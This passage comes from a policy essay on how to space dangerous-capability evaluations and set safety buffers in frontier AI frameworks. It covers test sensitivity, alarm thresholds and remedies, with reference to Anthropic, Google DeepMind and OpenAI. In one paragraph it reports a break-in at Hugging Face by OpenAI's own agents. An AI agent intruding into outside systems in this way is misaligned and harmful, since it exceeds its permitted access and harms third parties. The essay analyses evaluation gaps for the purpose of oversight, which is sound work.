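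In another scenario, the sensitivity collapses above level 6, as it might if nobody had built harder tests. The weaker set of tests then misses the crossing completely 40% of the time. The stronger set misses it about 10% of the time, because it usually catches the system between levels 5 and 6. When the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

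These lags come from the tests rather than the schedule, so a developer has to add them to the interval between assessments. If the threshold in the simulation is the alarm level and one step is a 4x increase in effective compute, an average lag of 0.5 steps is a 2x increase and an average lag of 1.5 steps is an 8x increase, which is more than Anthropic's entire intended buffer. This conversion is only an illustration, and the sensitivities in the simulation are invented. Bova and colleagues say real ones are hard to infer from published evaluations.

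The simulation also gives a reason not to test only at the red line. A developer that does so can't see the trend toward it, and may cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between severe tests and tests near the current level of the best systems.

### What the remedies buy and what they cost

The next table applies the spacing rule to the steeper 32-step example, with the red line at 50% and growth of 9x a year. The calculation assumes each alarm goes off at the point where it has an even chance of doing so. The last column gives the worst-case time left for testing and response.

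| Alarm | Interval | Buffer | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in 10 tries | 4x | 2.4x | none |
| One success in 10 tries | 2x | 2.4x | 1 month |
| One success in 100 tries | 4x | 3.6x | none |
| One success in 100 tries | 2x | 3.6x | 3 months |
| 80% success per step | 4x | 4.6x | 25 days |
| 80% success per step | 2x | 4.6x | 4.6 months |

For people who think the jump is real, the natural remedy is to shorten the interval from 4x to 2x. That doubles the number of assessments, from about 1.6 to 3.2 a year at this pace, and more of them would fall in the middle of a training run, when testing is hardest. A shorter interval helps if the buffer turns out smaller than expected, but not in the other case Barnett and Thiergart describe, where the warning sign and the danger appear at the same time.

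Lowering the alarm level also fits the second view, especially for attackers who can tolerate many failures. But it also causes more false alarms, each of which would have paused training under Anthropic's 2023 rules. After several of these, a company may stop taking the alarm seriously. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing. When a deadline is close, they write, people dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their effort justifying the dismissal.

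An alarm based on partial progress suits the first view because it uses a smooth score to predict the jump. It also needs few attempts. Ten runs by a model that gets 80% of steps right produce about 50 results on individual steps, enough to put its true rate between roughly 66% and 90%. Even at 90%, the red line is still 2.8x away. If ten failed runs are scored only as failures, they guarantee a distance of just 1.5x.

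But this alarm goes off very early. A model with 80% reliability per step gets past only four of the 32 steps on average and finishes about one attempt in 1,300. The red line would still be over eight months away at the steeper slope and about 17 months away at the gentler one. A developer that put strict safeguards in place at that point would pay for them and annoy legitimate users long before it had to. The Last Ones also suggests that one step may be much harder than the rest, in which case average reliability per step would be a misleading measure of the distance to the red line.

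Testing more often as a model nears the alert threshold avoids most of that cost. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets the company run early-warning tests more often, or change their alert thresholds, if progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The paper criticizes the company for not describing the buffer or explaining what determines how often it tests.

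The spacing rule can determine when to shorten the interval between assessments. A developer on a 4x schedule has to switch to a shorter interval at least 4x before the alarm level, or the model could pass both the switch point and the alarm level between two assessments. In the steeper example with the ten-try alarm, the switch should come when the model gets about 56% of steps right. Testing at every 2x from there to the alarm level adds only about one assessment. This approach combines the first two views, because a smooth score sets the timing and a pass-fail test sets off the alarm. It fails if the smooth score doesn't measure the obstacle that matters, so a developer should keep a maximum interval even when the score looks low.

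The last remedy is to put the safeguards in place before the model fails the test. It suits the third view best, because it protects against gains from tools and inference budgets as well as from training. It also makes the timing of assessments much less critical, because crossing a red line unnoticed does much less harm if the safeguards required beyond it already apply. The developer then has to worry about the next red line instead.

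OpenAI did part of this with Astra, since it began to respond before it had established that the model met the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints among the steps the company took to protect the model internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency: the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. So the accident may have hastened the safeguards as much as the test results did.

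This precaution can interrupt work that turns out to have been safe. If Astra had stayed below Critical, OpenAI would have paused all those workloads unnecessarily. A developer can also take this precaution only for dangers it understands well enough to guard against. If nobody has invented the safeguards for a red line yet, the developer must still choose between a wide buffer and a short interval between assessments.

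### Two numbers that would settle the interval

Every buffer in these calculations depends on a slope that no developer has published for a dangerous task. Developers could measure it by recording success rates at successive checkpoints. Steep crossings, where this data matters most, also take the fewest attempts to measure, provided the developer tests checkpoints on both sides. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts at each, while telling 20% from 80% takes about ten.

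The results companies publish now often can't be used this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. Anthropic counted challenges and allowed 30 attempts on each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. Neither number can be used as a count of independent attempts. A bare "0%" is even less useful, because it may have been rounded down. For each checkpoint, a developer would need to publish the number of attempts, the number of successes, the inference budget and how far the failed attempts got.

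The other missing number is the growth in effective compute between releases. The limits on the Zero Energy results put GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate at 22% or less (if it had 12 attempts) and GPT-6 Astra's at 76% or more. If effective compute doubled between the two models, the crossing width on a one-step curve would be at most about 3.5x. If effective compute grew tenfold, the width could be as much as 66x.

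At a width of 3.5x, the ten-try rule gives a buffer of 2.1x, so even assessments at every 2x would leave almost no time to respond. At 66x, the buffer is about 12x, and Anthropic's old 4x interval would leave comfortable time. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the ratio of the two models' compute, without revealing either amount.
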